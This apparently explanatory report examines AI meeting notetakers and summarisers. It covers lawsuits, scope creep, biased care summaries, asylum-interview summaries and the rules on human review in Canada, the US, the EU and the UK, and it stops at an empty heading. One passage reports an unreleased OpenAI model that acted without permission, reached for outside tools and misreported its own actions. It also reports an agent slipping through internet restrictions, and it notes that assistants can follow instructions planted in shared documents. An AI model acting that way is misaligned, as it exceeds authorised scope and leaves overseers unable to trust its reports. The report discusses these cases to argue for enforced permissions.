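On 13 August 2026, a federal judge in California allowed the main wiretapping and voiceprint claims against Otter.ai to proceed and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Otter argued that it was only the meeting host's recording tool. According to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*, the judge distinguished Otter from a supplier that only serves its customer, because the plaintiffs allege that Otter keeps the conversations and uses them to improve its own models.

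Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that the court decided the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter eavesdropped, which they still have to prove. Clifford Chance overstates the decision by describing it as a finding that Otter eavesdropped.

Organisations that use such tools may also face legal risk. In November 2026 a mother sued a children's hospital in Ohio, alleging that it used an AI documentation tool to record her children's visits without meaningful notice, according to National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes another suit, over a restaurant's telephone agent. The plaintiff argues that a notice that the call "will be recorded" did not tell her that an outside AI company would use what she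 said. Both claims are unproven, but they suggest that a useful notice names the supplier and tells people whether the supplier trains AI on their words.

### What the tool may do

Limiting the tool's actions gives people time to notice an error before it has effects. A tool that can email clients might send a message within a minute of a meeting, wrongly telling a client that it is out of the pilot.

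The World Health Organization applies similar reasoning to live AI interpretation. Pujari allows it with supervision and editing, but warns that interpreting as people speak leaves no time for human review.

An organisation can state a limit in an instruction or enforce it with permissions. An instruction tells a model or a person what not to do, and works only if they comply. A permission controls what an account is able to do, whatever the model produces. For the meeting tool, the two might look like this:

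| Limit | Stated in an instruction | Enforced by permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | A policy tells managers not to record disciplinary hearings | The personnel department's accounts cannot start the tool |
| Readers | The tool's prompt tells it to email only attendees | The mail server refuses any address outside the team |
| Actions | The prompt tells the tool not to create tasks | The tool has no access to the task tracker |
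| Purposes | A policy forbids using summaries in appraisals | No full equivalent, though deleting old transcripts removes some of the opportunity |

By this test, most of the exclusion lists above are instructions that depend on a busy organiser remembering a policy. A department that wants more certainty should also change the settings.

An instruction to a model is a weak safeguard, as recent experience at OpenAI shows. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also sometimes inaccurate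 about what it had and hadn't done, so its own reports would have been poor evidence that it had kept to its limits.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one trained to persist may continue when it should have asked. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the unreleased model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness. A supplier trying to make a meeting assistant more helpful could face the same trade-off.

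These reports give no failure rates, and OpenAI never released the model, so the case doesn't show how often a notetaker would exceed its instructions. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests it fell only slightly short. Still, a leading developer could not make a capable model keep to its scope reliably enough for release, so a prompt instruction should not be the only safeguard against a false summary reaching a client.

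An assistant that reads a shared document may follow instructions someone else wrote in it instead of the team's. This can do less damage if the assistant has no permission to send external email.

Permissions can fail too. Mint also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The team should test the tool's limits by trying to get past them, for example by asking it to email an outside address that a colleague controls and checking whether the message arrives.

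Permissions don't prevent mistakes within the limits they set. A tool that can email only the eight attendees can still send all eight a false deadline, or an accurate remark that one of them was not meant to see. The permitted actions therefore need to be narrow, and the tool's account should have only the access its task requires.

### What people may use the summaries for

Limiting what a summary may be used for keeps people from relying on it where it is not accurate enough. Among the World Health Organization's entries, *Internal facing* (Pujari, 2026) allows staff to automate scheduling but not tasks that need human judgement, such as performance reviews. Similarly, the British ban on recording HR investigations expressly covers recordings made as evidence or for the file.

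Software can rarely limit what a summary is used for, because anyone who can read it can use it for another purpose. A manager may open a summary to check a launch date, then remember a line about an employee when writing that person's appraisal. The team can make this less likely by deleting transcripts after a month and keeping summaries out of personnel files, but it still has to rely on readers to respect the limit.

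Labels help people comply with limits on how a summary is used. Maryland forbids staff to remove the "Created by AI" label from summaries. Harvard FAS's wording is more useful because it includes the name of the person who edited the summary and where to send corrections. The team could add a line about purpose, such as "Written as a reminder for attendees; check the recording before relying on it for anything else." However, someone who pastes one action item into another document will probably leave out the label.

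Limits should also cover how the supplier uses the data. Maryland tells staff to opt out of model training. The notetaker Granola trains on anonymised data from some plans unless the user opts out, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). The company says it can't guarantee that it didn't use the data before the user opted out. It also says that data can't be extracted from a model after training. Customers should therefore choose this setting before their first meeting.

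### How scope widens without a decision

An exception to the British policy requires a business case and approval, but a product update can widen a tool's scope much further without either.

Suppose the supplier adds a feature that puts action items directly into the task tracker, switched on by default, and the client can see the tracker. Before the update, 10% of summaries contained a material error, and attendees caught a third of these errors. They later corrected 80% of the missed errors at £20 each, and each uncorrected error cost £50, so the expected loss was about £1.70 per summary. After the update, the error rate and the share caught stay the same, but people correct only half of the missed errors, at £100 each, and each uncorrected error costs £500 because the client has acted on it. The expected loss rises to £20 per summary, more than eleven times as much.

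One employee's sign-in can also widen the scope. According to Barnes & Thornburg, a user who grants Otter access may connect it to their calendar, mail and chat. It then joins all their meetings, including ones they declined, and emails notes to the other attendees, which prompts some to sign up too. A tool the team tested on one weekly meeting could soon be recording a disciplinary hearing in another department. If an administrator later revokes its access, Otter still keeps what it has already captured. Administrators should therefore block unapproved tools before anyone connects them.

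A lawsuit against Google also concerns default settings. The plaintiffs allege that Google turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet without users' knowledge. According to Bleicher and Landis, a court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or any concrete harm, and they have since amended it. The court also noted that the plaintiffs could turn the features off, but that option helps only people who know the features are on.

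A search assistant can widen scope even if every permission stays the same. Suppose the team keeps transcripts of fifty planning meetings in a folder that the whole department can open. Nobody outside the team reads them because it would be tedious, and the team relies on that. Then the organisation adds an assistant that answers questions from every file the user can open. A manager asks which staff miss their deadlines and gets an answer in seconds, drawn from all fifty transcripts and including anything the transcription tool misheard or credited to the wrong person.

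To prevent this, the team should restrict the folder to people who need it, exclude the transcripts from the search index, and delete them on schedule. To catch changes to the tool itself, someone should keep a dated list of its settings, its recipients and the systems it can reach, and compare the list with the live settings each month and after every update. If they find a feature that nobody chose, the team can switch it off until someone has decided whether the tool needs new approval.

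## How summaries end up in high-consequence decisions

A meeting summary can become evidence against an employee without anyone deciding to use it that way. Each step toward that use usually seems reasonable to the person taking it, but removes something that would have helped someone find a mistake.

### From a reminder to a poor rating

At a meeting in March, the tool turns Owen's "Mm, yeah" about the onboarding guide into "Owen agreed to deliver the onboarding guide by Friday." Owen skims the email and doesn't reply. In October a manager who joined over the summer searches for his name while preparing appraisals. She finds the line but no guide from that week, and copies the line into her notes as a missed deadline. In November that note helps justify a rating of "below expectations", and Owen loses a pay rise.

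| When | What happens | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The day of the meeting | The tool turns "Mm, yeah" into an agreement with a deadline | Owen's hesitation, and the fact that nobody mentioned Friday |
| The following week | Owen doesn't reply to the email | The easiest chance to object, while everyone remembers the conversation |
| April | The system deletes the recording and transcript on schedule | The only proof of what Owen said |
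| By October | People forget the meeting, and the new manager arrives | Witnesses |
| October | The manager copies one line into her notes | The label that called the summary an AI-generated reminder |
| November | She completes the rating without showing Owen her notes | His chance to object before the decision |

The manager hasn't been careless by ordinary standards, because a line written on the day is usually better evidence than anyone's memory eight months later. Even if she asks Owen, he can only say that he doesn't remember promising anything, which is also what he would say if he had promised and forgotten.

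By November nobody can check the line, so the detection rate, d, is close to zero. Nobody is likely to correct the error later either, so r is also close to zero. The expected loss formula then simplifies to L = p × c_perm. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a material error about Owen, and a wrong rating costs him £1,500. Each summary the manager relies on then carries an expected loss of £30, which falls on Owen and not on the team that saves time by using the tool. In the earlier reminders example, the expected loss was about £1.70.

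The risk also grows with the number of summaries she reads. If she searches 45 weekly summaries and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one contains a material error about Owen is about 60% (1 − 0.98⁴⁵).

Handwritten minutes could end up in an appraisal the same way, but few teams took them at every routine meeting, and even fewer could search them by name. A searchable record could also help Owen by showing the manager work he finished in February that she never saw, but only if he can see the same summaries and point to the useful ones.

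Some employers already record conversations much closer to an appraisal. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, uses an AI notetaker in supervision sessions between social workers and their seniors. Its service director, Stephen Morgan, says in the transcript of CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that people enjoy an uninterrupted hour of conversation and get a list of actions at the end. He doesn't report anyone using those lists to rate staff, but a manager looking for evidence about staff would find the lists more useful than the minutes of a planning meeting.

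### How a true summary can change an outcome

Small errors matter more in decisions about people, partly because many of those decisions are yes or no. In a close case, a slight change of emphasis can turn an approval into a refusal.

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an asylum claimant gives one date for leaving his country at his first interview and another at his second, and explains that the interpreter misheard him the first time. The summary reads, "The claimant gave two different dates for his departure." A caseworker who must judge whether he is honest then sees the inconsistency but not his explanation for it.

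Lawyers have raised this point about two AI tools that the UK government uses in asylum cases, one to summarise interviews and one to search for information about countries. EIN, a British information service on immigration law, quotes a legal opinion that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider rather than simply indexing" what exists. A caseworker can therefore read the summary instead of the interview, which she would still need to read if the tool only indexed it.

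Rickman (2025) measured changes of emphasis directly in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Four language models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Any consistent difference between the summaries for "Mr Smith" and "Mrs Smith" had to come from the model.

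Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in the topics it covered or the words it used. Google's Gemma used terms for physical health about 5% more often for men, and terms for mental health about 8% more often. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, it described a man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and a woman with the same record as independent and able to maintain her personal care despite her limitations.

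Gemma produced this gap mainly by leaving out women's conditions, rather than by inventing illnesses for the men. Rickman searched for cases where any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original record, and found only 18 across all four models. For example, Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for a man, but wrote "subsequent health complications" for a woman.

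Councils allocate care by need, so a woman whose needs sound milder may wait longer or receive less. Rickman didn't test whether care managers would make different decisions. He accepts that meeting the person should correct some first impressions, but thinks it optimistic to expect that to remove the whole effect. Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024 and his records ran to at most 500 words, so the percentages don't describe current products. But the two models differed in a way nobody could have predicted from their age or size, which is a good reason to test each model before using it on records like these.

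Ordinary review would not have found the problem. A social worker who compared Mrs Smith's summary with her record could find support for every sentence and approve it. The pattern appears only when someone compares many summaries of matched records. Parker (2026) similarly warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* that a social worker may find persistent, low-level gender bias harder to spot than plainly inaccurate content.

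### Asylum interviews

The transcript of an asylum interview can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of a tool that summarises these transcripts for caseworkers in two offices. Staff logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without. With a summary, they reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. Checks on a sample of decisions found that a similar share were sound in both groups, and the checkers didn't attribute any unsound decisions to the tool.

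Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey. Of those, 77% thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but just 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23%, probably six people, were not fully confident in it.

The pilot had a safeguard that makes these results hard to apply elsewhere. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The comparison of decisions therefore doesn't show what caseworkers would do with summaries like those removed. The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Caseworkers could consult the transcript, but they might have to search 50 pages to check one doubtful line. Some said they saved little time for this reason.

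The Home Office extended its AI tool for summarising asylum interviews beyond the pilot in April 2026, according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). Officials checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). Illingworth's account draws on documents from a campaign group. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries the tool generated between April and July.

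The 22% may not be comparable with the pilot's 9%. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical failure is a misspelt village name or a missing account of torture. But the loss of the safeguard matters even if the error rate is still 9%. In the pilot, specialists caught the faulty summaries before they were used. Now experts check about one summary in 330, so caseworkers have to find nearly all the faults themselves.

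Whether caseworkers do depends on how carefully they still read the transcript. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department says trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools "cannot be used in isolation". Illingworth describes the summary as what the decision-maker "actually reads". Neither gives figures on how often caseworkers open the transcript or how much of it they read. The pilot's evidence on over-reliance came from 11 interviews. Nobody interviewed felt the summary had influenced them, but people may not notice such influence.

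Caseworkers may have saved the 23 minutes by reading the whole transcript faster because they already knew the outline of the claim, which would be a real gain. Or they may have skipped pages, cutting short the check that is supposed to make the tool safe. A log of the pages each caseworker opened would help settle the question and would cost little compared with an appeal.

### Social work and medical records

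Social workers have strong reasons to want these tools. Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that they spend only about a fifth of the week face to face with the people they support. Morgan says his council's pilot saved each worker up to nine hours a week. In probation, a similar tool saved 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings, or about ten minutes a meeting, according to government figures in Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*.

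The institute's researchers interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers who had used the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said at the CELCIS webinar that some workers were keeping normal hours for the first time in years, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Many felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes.

They also described serious errors. One record included an account of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker removed the account before filing the record. Another discussed the weather or someone's pets instead of focusing on the parents' intense arguments and their child's distress. A reader might notice the irrelevant material without realising what it had displaced.

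How well people check the records varies widely. Some social workers check every line, and a few take so long that the tool saves them no time. Others skim for two minutes and paste the text into the council's system. Bruff said that nobody reported uncorrected AI errors in their own records, but people had seen what they believed were such errors in colleagues' records. So some social workers who are confident in their checking are probably missing errors, though interviews can't establish how many. Bruff also said that councils tend to measure efficiency savings more than the quality of the records.

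A social worker who attended a conversation can check the record of it better than an asylum caseworker can check an account of someone else's interview. But a colleague who takes over the case, or a court deciding where a child should live, did not attend the conversation and may see only an account signed by a professional. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* notes that some tools produce documents already formatted for public-sector systems. This saves effort but removes a step in which someone would have had to rewrite the draft and might have noticed a mistake.

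Bruff wants decision-makers to be able to identify records written with AI, and asks how much weight a court should give them. Dumfries and Galloway seems to be making such records harder to identify. Every worker must edit and take ownership of the note, and line managers check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. This is a good aim, because a child's file should not be full of stock phrases. But if a worker improves the style and misses an error, a later reader has no sign that the record began as an AI draft.

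Checking also matters to the public. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) gave carers in England one of three descriptions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool took the notes and the social worker checked them. The third said the tool took the notes but did not mention a check, and it scored far worse on almost everything. The checked version scored better than handwritten notes on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. People seem willing to accept AI notes if somebody checks them, but they may expect a more thorough check than a two-minute skim.

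Medical notes pose a similar problem, because later clinicians may rely on a faulty AI-written note if nobody corrects it. *One note in three* counted faulty notes of this kind. Durham University describes an article arguing that these tools are less like a stenographer than like another clinician in the room, who selects what to record and makes assumptions. The article contains no measurements. Neither source traces a faulty note to a wrong treatment, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

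### Claims for public funding

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two Portuguese funding programmes that used the same language model, GPT-4o, in very different ways.

The larger programme repaid people for energy-saving home improvements. It received about 80,000 applications with around eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per application. The model extracted details such as the buyer's name and the invoice amount, and the system compared them with the application form. If an applicant claimed €1,254 and the invoice showed €1,323, the system marked the item for a manual check. If the two matched, it marked the item as needing no verification. It also flagged for reviewers the roughly 10% of documents it couldn't process.

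This design gives the reviewer a precise question and the document that answers it. It also protects applicants from many of the system's errors. If the system reports a false mismatch, the reviewer can look at the invoice and accept it, so the applicant doesn't lose a valid claim as long as the reviewer actually looks. A false match may let an ineligible claim through, which loses the programme money but doesn't deny anyone a valid claim. False matches are harder to catch because the label implies that no check is needed.

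In a test on 200 applications, reviewers could skip the manual check for about 76% of fields. The outputs were accurate in 88% of cases, and most errors were minor or easy to spot. Reviewers worked about 20% faster with the system. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. That may be right, but this is a simple before-and-after comparison, so changes in the mix of applications or the reviewers' experience could also explain the drop.

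The other programme helped companies to expand abroad. Applications ran to more than 50 pages, and the model summarised them for reviewers, who then wrote their own summaries. Marques and colleagues compared the model's summaries with the reviewers' using cosine similarity, where a score of 1 means the method detects no difference between two texts. The average score was 0.77 for 50 past applications that reviewers had summarised without AI, and 0.99 for 11 recent ones where they had the AI's summary. Scores on other measures, which count shared words and phrases, rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

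Marques and colleagues present this as better alignment and say that the tool helps reviewers standardise their evaluations. A less favourable explanation is that the reviewers copied the AI's summaries with small edits. Eleven applications are too few to tell which explanation is right, and a reviewer might read all 50 pages and still reuse a draft that she found accurate. Either careful agreement or copying could have produced the high score. If reviewers did copy, they would probably have repeated any omission from the AI's summary in one attributed to a person.

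Reviewers therefore had very different work in the two programmes, although both used the same model. In the home-improvement programme, reviewers followed a flag to a particular document, while those in the business programme had a finished text that they could adopt without reopening the application. An organisation that wants help with consequential files should prefer flags to finished text wherever the question is factual enough to allow it.

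### Correcting the summary and undoing the decision

The cases differ in how far the person affected can correct the summary or reverse what follows from it.

| Use | Was the source record available? | Did the decision-maker consult it? | Could the person correct the summary? | Could the outcome be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's appraisal | No, after a month | No | By replying to the email in March; after that, only if the manager showed him her notes | The rating, yes; a missed promotion, perhaps not |
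| Asylum claims | Yes, but the pilot's summaries had no references to it | The Home Office says the tool replaces no stage; it has published no figures | No; claimants can correct the interview record but never see the summary | On appeal |
| Rickman's care records | Yes | Not tested | Not tested; Mrs Smith might find nothing false to correct | By a new assessment, though not the months without care |
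| Social work records | Not reported, but the social worker remembers the meeting | From a two-minute skim to every line | Only if they see the record | Depends on the decision; lost years with a family cannot be restored |
| Medical notes | Only if the clinic keeps the recording | Later clinicians may have only the note | Only if they read it | Depends on the treatment |
| Home-improvement claims | Yes | For items that the system flagged | Indirectly, through clarification requests and appeals | Mostly, because the loss is money |

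The right to see a summary helps little if it comes too late. Morgan points out that adults who grew up in care ask to see their files, and he believes the notetaker gives them a fuller account of their early lives, which may be true for many of them. But someone who finds an invented sentence in her file at 30 can't undo a decision a court made when she was six.

Asylum claimants can win protection on appeal, but they cannot recover the time spent waiting. Appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average when EIN reported on the pilot in April 2025. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* puts the backlog at 104,400 cases, nearly double the figure a year earlier.

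The tribunal may also work from AI summaries. Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges have training and permission to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, summarise bundles of evidence and draw up timelines. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain responsible for the judgment. An appeal is still a fresh look at the evidence if the judge reads the interview, but if she relies on a summary, the second model may omit the interpreter's mistake just as the first did.

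The claimant can try to prevent this by giving the explanation again. If the refusal letter mentions the two dates, he will know what to address. But according to Open Rights Group, the Home Office doesn't tell claimants when AI has summarised their case, so he has no reason to ask whether the caseworker saw his explanation.

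## When human review is required, and what it must contain

Canada, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have rules for high-consequence decisions made with the help of AI. Those rules differ on when they cover an AI summary and on whether careful human review matters.

Suppose a government department is hiring an events manager, and the meeting tool records the interviews. It compares each candidate's interview and application with the criteria in the job advertisement. Its summary for Nadia reads, "Strong on logistics and suppliers. No experience of managing a budget. Partial match." Nadia told the interviewers that she ran a £200,000 budget for four months while her manager was on leave, but the summary omits this. Grace, who missed the interview, decides who goes through to the final round. She might read the application, listen to the recording and reach her own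 conclusion, or she might read only the summary and click "reject".

### Canada's scope test and four impact levels

Canada's federal rules would cover Nadia's summary whichever of these Grace does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Appointing someone to the public service is an example. A summary of client information for an officer who decides eligibility is in scope, even though the officer makes the final decision. The directive would not apply if the same software summarized an unclassified news article for colleagues, because nobody's rights depend on that summary.

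The system must also belong to a federal department, date from after April 2020 (or have changed significantly since), replace or assist human judgement, and be in use on real cases. A program that only applies a fixed legal age limit is out of scope because it involves no judgement. A pilot is in scope if its outputs contribute to decisions about real people. Departments must reassess a system when they start using it for a different service, so a meeting tool that moved from planning meetings to job interviews would need a new assessment.

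The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version that took effect in April 2023, has four impact levels. The department uses an Algorithmic Impact Assessment to work out a system's level, which determines how much oversight the system needs.

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Human involvement | Approval to operate | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
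| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Not required | None | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Not required | None | Documentation on the system |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must intervene at set points and make the final decision | The department's deputy head | Documentation and courses |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As at Level III | The Treasury Board | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |

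From Level II upwards, the department must also have a qualified expert review the system before launch, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. This review covers the system, not individual decisions. At the higher levels, the department must give anyone refused a benefit or service an explanation in plain language.

A system can therefore fall under the directive without anyone having to check its individual outputs, because Levels I and II allow it to decide alone. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, but the directive doesn't specify what that person has to read. Grace could meet this requirement by clicking "reject". Canada's test is good at identifying which summaries matter, but a department needs another standard for the review itself.

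### The American test: what justifies the decision

In the United States, whether the summary falls under the strictest rules depends on how Grace uses it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the rules for federal agencies. It applies the strictest ones to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, health or access to employment. AI can contribute to such a decision without being high-impact if the decision doesn't rest mainly on its output.

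Vought presumes that some uses are high-impact, including hiring, promotion, performance management and recommending disciplinary action. An agency can overcome the presumption if an official explains in writing why the use doesn't meet the definition. Otherwise it must follow minimum practices, which include testing the tool before deployment, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training its operators, and giving people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the tool or get a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions, but Canada's rules would cover the same pilots if they affected real applicants.

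Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, applied this test to hiring on 27 August 2026. He directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, and wants agencies to use more AI to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. In his view, a candidate summary is generally not high-impact if it refers back to the candidate's documents and the deciding official independently reviews those documents and bases the decision on that review, not on the summary.

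If officials in practice only ratify the tool's output, the use is high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step". One sign is a written reason for rejecting someone that merely restates the AI's reason. Under this test, Nadia's summary is high-impact if Grace clicks "reject" after reading three sentences, but not if she works from the application and recording. Kupor also expects agencies to check the tool's accuracy by sampling its results, especially those that would remove an applicant.

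This has the great merit of depending on what officials do, and it rewards agencies for real review by sparing them some paperwork. But a summary can influence a decision without justifying it. Suppose Grace reads the summary first and comes to think of Nadia as weak. She then opens the application, notices three jobs in four years, and rejects her for that. Her reason comes from the record, but she might never have looked for it if the summary had mentioned the budget.

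Kupor tries to exclude such cases by requiring agencies to ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. Nobody can observe what Grace would have decided without the summary. An agency could estimate how often such decisions differ by giving a second official a sample of the same files without the summaries, but the memo doesn't require this.

Good review of individual cases also doesn't replace the practices that the agency is excused from. It can't reveal a bias like the one Rickman found in care summaries, and Kupor's sampling would reveal such a bias only if someone compared groups of candidates.

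The agency also makes the determination, and its chief AI officer can overturn it. Vought requires the agency to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, which outsiders can then question, but they would still need the logs to know whether officials opened the files.

### The EU test: what the tool is for

Under the EU's AI Act, a tool's classification depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk by default, including selecting job candidates, evaluating workers, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits and helping to examine asylum applications. Article 6(3) exempts a tool with a listed use if it meets at least one of four conditions.

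The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, illustrate them:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Meets the condition | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews around people's calendars | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the assessor |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a promotion report after the manager has decided | Proposing a substantially different decision |
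| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias | An audit that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| (d) A preparatory task | Compiling attendance records that staff entered themselves | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

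The recruiters' audit fails because a system on the list never qualifies for an exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, reliability or health. A tool that predicts which applicants will be reliable employees is profiling them, though one that sorts them by age may not be.

According to the European Commission, a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Grace's review doesn't change what the tool is for, and a supplier can't make it low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement matters only as evidence of the task the tool performs, as when a manager has finished her report before the tool is used on it. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk classification.

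Suppliers also can't avoid the category by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. Suppose one component transcribes Nadia's interview, another picks out passages about each criterion, and a third rates the match. The first might be exempt by itself, but if the combined output of all three materially influences the decision about her, the European Commission would judge them as a single system. The same applies to linked AI agents.

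None of the draft's worked employment examples covers a plain summary of a candidate, so its classification has to be inferred. A tool that organises CV information in a searchable database is exempt, but one that assesses how well a candidate's experience fits the selection criteria is high-risk. Nadia's "partial match" is such an assessment, and it probably counts as profiling too.

A prose summary with no rating is harder to classify because it may look preparatory. A preparatory task must not affect the substance of the decision, and the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. A summary that leaves out Nadia's budget affects the substance even if it contains no opinion about her. It is safer to assume that the exemption covers a list of her jobs by date but not a summary that selects what Grace should know about her.

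A tool's intended purpose is the one its supplier gives it in advertising as well as instructions. According to the European Commission, if a supplier presents a general tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the tool's intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material shows the tool summarising job interviews. An employer can also take on a supplier's duties by giving an ordinary tool a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether a manager gives it such a purpose by copying one line from a meeting summary into an appraisal, as Owen's manager did.

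These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) reports that the consultation closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final version. The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

### SCHUFA and meaningful human involvement

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a separate rule closer to the American test. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A supplier might argue that a tool that only informs Grace never makes such a decision.

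The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On the facts before the court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Without this rule, borrowers would struggle to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could claim that it had decided nothing.

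It isn't settled how far this extends to text. A rating such as "partial match" resembles a score, especially if the department rejects nearly everyone who gets it. A page of prose leaves more for Grace to decide, though she may follow it as closely as she would a rating.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the equivalent rule. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If such a decision is significant, the person affected is entitled to receive information about it, make representations, contest it, and obtain human intervention. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it. For the Home Office's asylum summaries, whether the caseworkers' involvement is meaningful would depend on how much of each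 interview they read.

### One candidate under five tests

The table applies each jurisdiction's test to Nadia's summary as if the department were there. The last column replaces the summary with a plain list of her jobs.

| Test | Grace decides from the application and recording | Grace ratifies the summary | The tool only lists Nadia's jobs by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Covered, because it presents information to the person deciding |
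| US "principal basis" test | Generally not high-impact, if the agency documents the review | High-impact | Depends on whether Grace reviews the record behind the list |
| EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | High-risk | High-risk | Probably exempt |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Not covered | Probably covered, if the ruling extends to summaries | Probably not covered |
| UK's 2025 Act | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

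All five tests cover, or probably cover, the case in which Grace ratifies the summary. They differ on whether they cover careful review because they regulate different things. The AI Act classifies a product before it reaches Grace, so the classification can't depend on how closely she will read. The American, GDPR and British tests apply to what happens in practice, so her conduct matters. Canada's test covers all three cases, which is practical because Level I systems have few duties.

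OPM and the European Commission disagree most directly about summaries that compare a candidate with set criteria. Kupor cites these summaries as an example of a use that is generally not high-impact when an official independently reviews the record. The Commission treats assessing a candidate against the criteria as high-risk, whoever reviews the assessment. An agency and a company using the same tool with equal care could therefore have very different duties.

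An organisation free to write its own rule would do well to combine two of these tests. Canada's test, which asks whether somebody will see the output while deciding something about a person, is the better trigger because a manager can apply it before anyone acts. OPM's distinction between reviewing and ratifying is a better guide to what should happen next. Using it as the trigger would require the organisation to know in advance how carefully its staff will read.

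### What adequate review contains

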